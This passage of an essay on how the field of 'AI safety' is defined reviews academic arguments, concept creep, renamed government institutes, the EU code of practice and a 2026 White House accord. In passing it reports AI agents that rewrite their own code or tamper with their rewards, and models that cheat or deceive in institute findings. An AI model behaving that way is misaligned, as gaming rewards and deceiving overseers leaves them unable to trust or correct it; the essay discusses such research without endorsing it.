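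For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around a different definition. The wide community ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The other two rank projects in the same way, but one considers only future catastrophes and the other only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the wide community would prevent the most harm, because it never discards a good project for an irrelevant reason.

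They also describe a subtler problem with the catastrophe definition. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current chatbot, and one adds a paragraph claiming that the results will apply to far more capable systems. Only that team's paper would count as AI safety, even if the claim is doubtful. The people most likely to write such a paragraph are those who already worry about catastrophe, so they end up deciding who belongs to the field.

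### Would a wide field rank projects by merit?

The comparison between the three communities favours the wide one, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that it ranks projects correctly. Suppose eight projects compete for four equal grants. Four reduce the risk of catastrophe and would prevent 10, 7, 4 and 2 units of harm. The other four address present harms and would prevent 9, 6, 3 and 1.

| How the four grants are awarded | Projects chosen | Harm prevented |
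|---|---|---|
| One fund that ranks all eight correctly | 10, 9, 7, 6 | 32 |
| One fund that considers only catastrophes | 10, 7, 4, 2 | 23 |
| One fund open to all, whose reviewers see only a fifth of the value of work on present harms | 10, 7, 4, 2 | 23 |
| Two separate funds with two grants each | 10, 7 and 9, 6 | 32 |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini in effect compare the first row with the second. A real fund with a wide remit might be closer to the third, because reviewers trained in one community may not recognise good work from the other. The fund would then make the same choices as a narrow one, even though it claimed to be open to everybody.

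The last row is also awkward for them, because two specialised funds do as well as one perfect fund. A narrow definition of AI safety therefore doesn't lower the total here if somebody else funds the rest. This result depends on how the money is divided. The total falls to 30 with three grants for catastrophes and one for present harms, and to 28 with the opposite division.

A wide definition of AI safety mostly replaces the argument about who belongs in the field with one about whose estimates to use. Nobody knows how to measure the value of the work reliably, and different plausible guesses about extinction can change the expected value of the same grant a hundredfold. The wide definition may still be an improvement, because reviewers would have to give estimates that others can challenge, rather than reject work as "out of scope" without explanation.

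Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that work on preventing catastrophes would lose out if the field were defined widely. They reply that this work would keep its priority if it deserved to, but they add that they suspect it doesn't, which will make the reply less reassuring to people who fear extinction.

They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Neither proposal requires perfect ranking. Albergotti mentions that Google moved about 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team. Such a move could spread the group's expertise through the company, but it could also leave nobody whose main job is to raise ethical objections.

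### What the wide definition leaves out

Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not want AI safety to cover every moral question about AI. They exclude many questions of power and legitimacy, such as who gave a housing office the right to rank applicants by software, a question that arises even if the ranking is accurate and harms no one. They also treat justice for people whom AI has already harmed as a separate goal from preventing more harm. They leave out hopeful projects too, such as using AI to create new forms of political representation.

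One view is that AI safety researchers usually take for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone could measure whether it has happened. People who question those assumptions are often doing another kind of work. For example, philosophers who dispute whether fairness can be measured are not yet trying to reduce unfairness.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw the field's boundary in a different place from Nelson and Lazar, whom they cite as allies. For Nelson and Lazar, making AI safe includes protecting democracy and social justice, so they would probably include some of the questions about power that Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that a project can belong to two fields. But if the same project can be both AI safety and political philosophy, the boundary can't do much to settle who gets funding or is invited to testify.

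### What researchers have published

Another approach is to look at what AI safety researchers do. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed papers. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers and added 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by whole papers, and removed any that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, about one in seven.

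Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when a program misreads a blurred medical scan. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their rewards. They also put the few papers that discuss existential risk directly in this group. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than the effort to prevent extinction and continues older work on making technology safe.

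The review's method makes that conclusion easier to reach. A search for "robust" returns many papers on noisy data, some by people who would not call themselves AI safety researchers, although the requirement of a safety motive removes some of these. The review also leaves out the forums where much of the argument about extinction takes place, and it includes few papers that had not passed peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. The search did not include "bias" or "fairness", so the review is better evidence that AI safety overlaps with engineering than that it overlaps with AI ethics.

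Their reasons for preferring a broad definition don't depend on the counts. They argue that tying AI safety to extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and may turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general. The last point is the most practical. A hospital manager who considers superintelligence a fantasy still needs to test her diagnostic software, and she may be less likely to if she associates testing with people who predict human extinction.

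Two arguments for defining AI safety broadly would produce somewhat different fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want to place AI safety within the older tradition of technological safety, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that counting only engineering work would exclude too much.

### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the way words for harm gradually broaden in meaning. In the 1970s researchers used "bullying" to mean children deliberately and repeatedly hurting someone weaker. The word later spread horizontally to new settings, such as the workplace and the internet, and vertically to milder behaviour, including unintentional or one-off acts.

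Fearnley and Habli argue that the same has happened to "safety" in AI. They start from safety science, which traditionally deals with harm to health, property and the environment. In their view, horizontal creep added systemic injustice, such as biased lending, and existential risk. Vertical creep added milder effects on mood and wellbeing, such as when a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot. They think the technology itself drove much of this, because older machines could not hold a conversation or influence an election.

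Extinction fits this account badly. An AI system that killed everyone would harm human health in the most traditional sense, though the scale of the harm and the speculative nature of the evidence would be new. Fearnley and Habli's argument is stronger for the milder outcome in which people survive but lose control of their future, because safety engineers have not usually counted lost autonomy as an injury.

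Which group looks like the newcomer also depends on where the history begins. Fearnley and Habli treat both extinction and injustice as later additions to an engineering term. Lin and colleagues begin with the worries about very advanced AI that became prominent in the mid-2000s, which makes bias the later addition. Nelson told Albergotti that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had defined the subject first, and broadly, so the people changing the definition were those trying to narrow it. The phrase "AI safety" probably owes most to people who feared catastrophe, but few people think that a word must keep its first meaning.

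Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who assess a system have to consider more of the ways it can hurt someone, and how those harms might combine. Another is that a developer has to say which harms its safety case covers and for whom, because "safe" could mean several things. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

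The drawbacks of a wide definition include quarrels within the field and a meaning of "safety" too broad to guide anybody. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. For instance, if a chatbot gives fewer wrong answers because it has become more capable, the company can advertise it as safer without having done any safety work.

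### The case for a narrow label

Albergotti collected the main arguments for defining the field narrowly in March 2024. Yudkowsky told him that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He also said that most people who work on AI bias scorn the risk of extinction, and guessed that they wanted to broaden every term for the work of preventing it in order to end that work.

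That may be true of some people who want a wide definition, but not all of them. Kirk-Giannini, for example, has published on the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The practical part of Yudkowsky's worry is harder to dismiss. If a government makes one AI safety office with 50 staff responsible for bias, privacy, jobs and extinction, the staff will probably spend most of their time on whatever produces complaints rather than on extinction, which won't produce any until it is too late.

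Albergotti compares such an office to the American agency that protects workers from physical injury. He imagines also making that agency responsible for discrimination, retraining, product safety and carbon emissions, and argues that no agency or profession could cope with so much. This is a good argument for dividing the work but a weaker one about the name of the field, since medicine includes both surgery and psychiatry even though doctors don't have to practise both.

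He also feared that political fights over one harm would damage work on the others. A few weeks earlier, Google's Gemini had generated pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, which became a symbol of what some conservatives call "woke AI". Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund called it absurd to use one term for both human survival and the diversity of generated pictures. If such disputes led voters to think of AI safety as censorship, a programme against biological weapons might lose its funding.

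Nelson replied that many of the broader concerns, including teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, have support in both American parties. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested that people who are worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes", which they can do without settling the argument. Fearnley and Habli likewise want researchers and officials to state what they mean by safety.

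### The institutes and summits lose the word

The British institute's history provides a rough test of these fears. It began in 2023 with a remit that included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy, according to Fearnley and Habli. This was wider than the remit Nelson described, which was limited to technical issues in advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

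In 2024, Albergotti described the American institute's mandate as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* calls the change a sharp departure, with more emphasis on American competitiveness and on threats from foreign AI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents it as the same core mission under a new name.

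Both descriptions are partly right. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for dangerous abilities, but privacy and workforce skills disappeared from its list of tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's own page under a still newer name, also lists a new task, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This task is in tension with testing, because a centre expected to defend the industry abroad has a reason not to find too many problems with its products.

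The renamings support Albergotti's prediction that bias would become a political liability. They offer less support for reserving "safety" for extinction risks, because the American government dropped that word too. The harms it kept on its list were those closest to traditional national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The effect Albergotti predicted is also hard to separate from the effect of the change of president, since an administration opposed to regulation might have cut the institute's remit whatever it was called.

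The 2023 summit at Bletchley was called the AI Safety Summit, but its successors were the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The agenda expanded to include jobs, public services and economic development, much of which even Harding and Kirk-Giannini would not call safety because it concerns benefits rather than harm. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, put growth ahead of safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

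In December 2025 the international network of safety institutes also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Some governments still use the word. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, and Japan, Canada and Singapore already had institutes with that name.

An institute's new name is not a reliable guide to what it will do. Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protection from deliberate attack, but some of the most important findings of Britain's AI Security Institute concern models that cheat or deceive without any attacker. The American centre has also written about cheating by AI agents, and by mid-November 2026 it had published practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing. Its remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the attack on Hugging Face had shown a risk that the remit does not name.

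### A narrow list within a wide law

The European Union chose its list of risks in a different way. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
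- harmful manipulation

The first draft also included large-scale discrimination. The final code still tells developers to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but gives them more freedom to decide which ones matter.

Someone who fears extinction could be content with that list, while an AI ethics researcher could see it as a defeat. However, the code covers only one part of the AI Act. Separate rules deal with hiring software and police use of face recognition, although many do not apply yet. The EU can therefore ask one group of specialists to concentrate on a few extreme risks without implying that other risks are unimportant.

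### The White House accord

The American government returned to the subject in June 2026, treating it as a matter of cyber security, with an executive order that asked AI companies to let officials examine advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked for a month's access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. President Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026).

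On 29 September, after the Hugging Face attack, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, and Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the companies promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of frontier models during training and use, commission independent outside assessments, and set up board committees to make sure the problems the assessors find are fixed.

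The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to computer systems. It also covers alignment and the training period, which makes it broader than the centre's written remit and closer to covering what went wrong at OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary and, in its own words, "morally binding", so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment rather than a fine.

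| Document | Harms or safeguards it names |
|---|---|
| Discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Societal harms (including bias and disruption to jobs), misuse, loss of control |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unauthorised access; monitoring of alignment |
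| American centre's remit, November 2026 | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones; hidden flaws in foreign systems |

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it would include a hospital's sepsis alert. This is an extreme case of vertical creep, and it could cause confusion if officials discussing a bill to ban superintelligence have to use the same term for a spam filter. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*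 (2026) points out that the new name does not address people's concerns.

In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days to recommend what the government should do. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* says the force's subjects include cyber and biological security and how AI companies report breaches.

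The American documents of 2026 include neither wrongful arrests like Angela Lipps's nor biased hiring programs. Leaving these harms off a list for frontier models matters mainly because the United States has no other federal AI law that covers them, whereas the AI Act is meant to cover them in Europe. They are left mostly to the states, to older laws on discrimination and civil rights, and to lawsuits by people who can find a lawyer.
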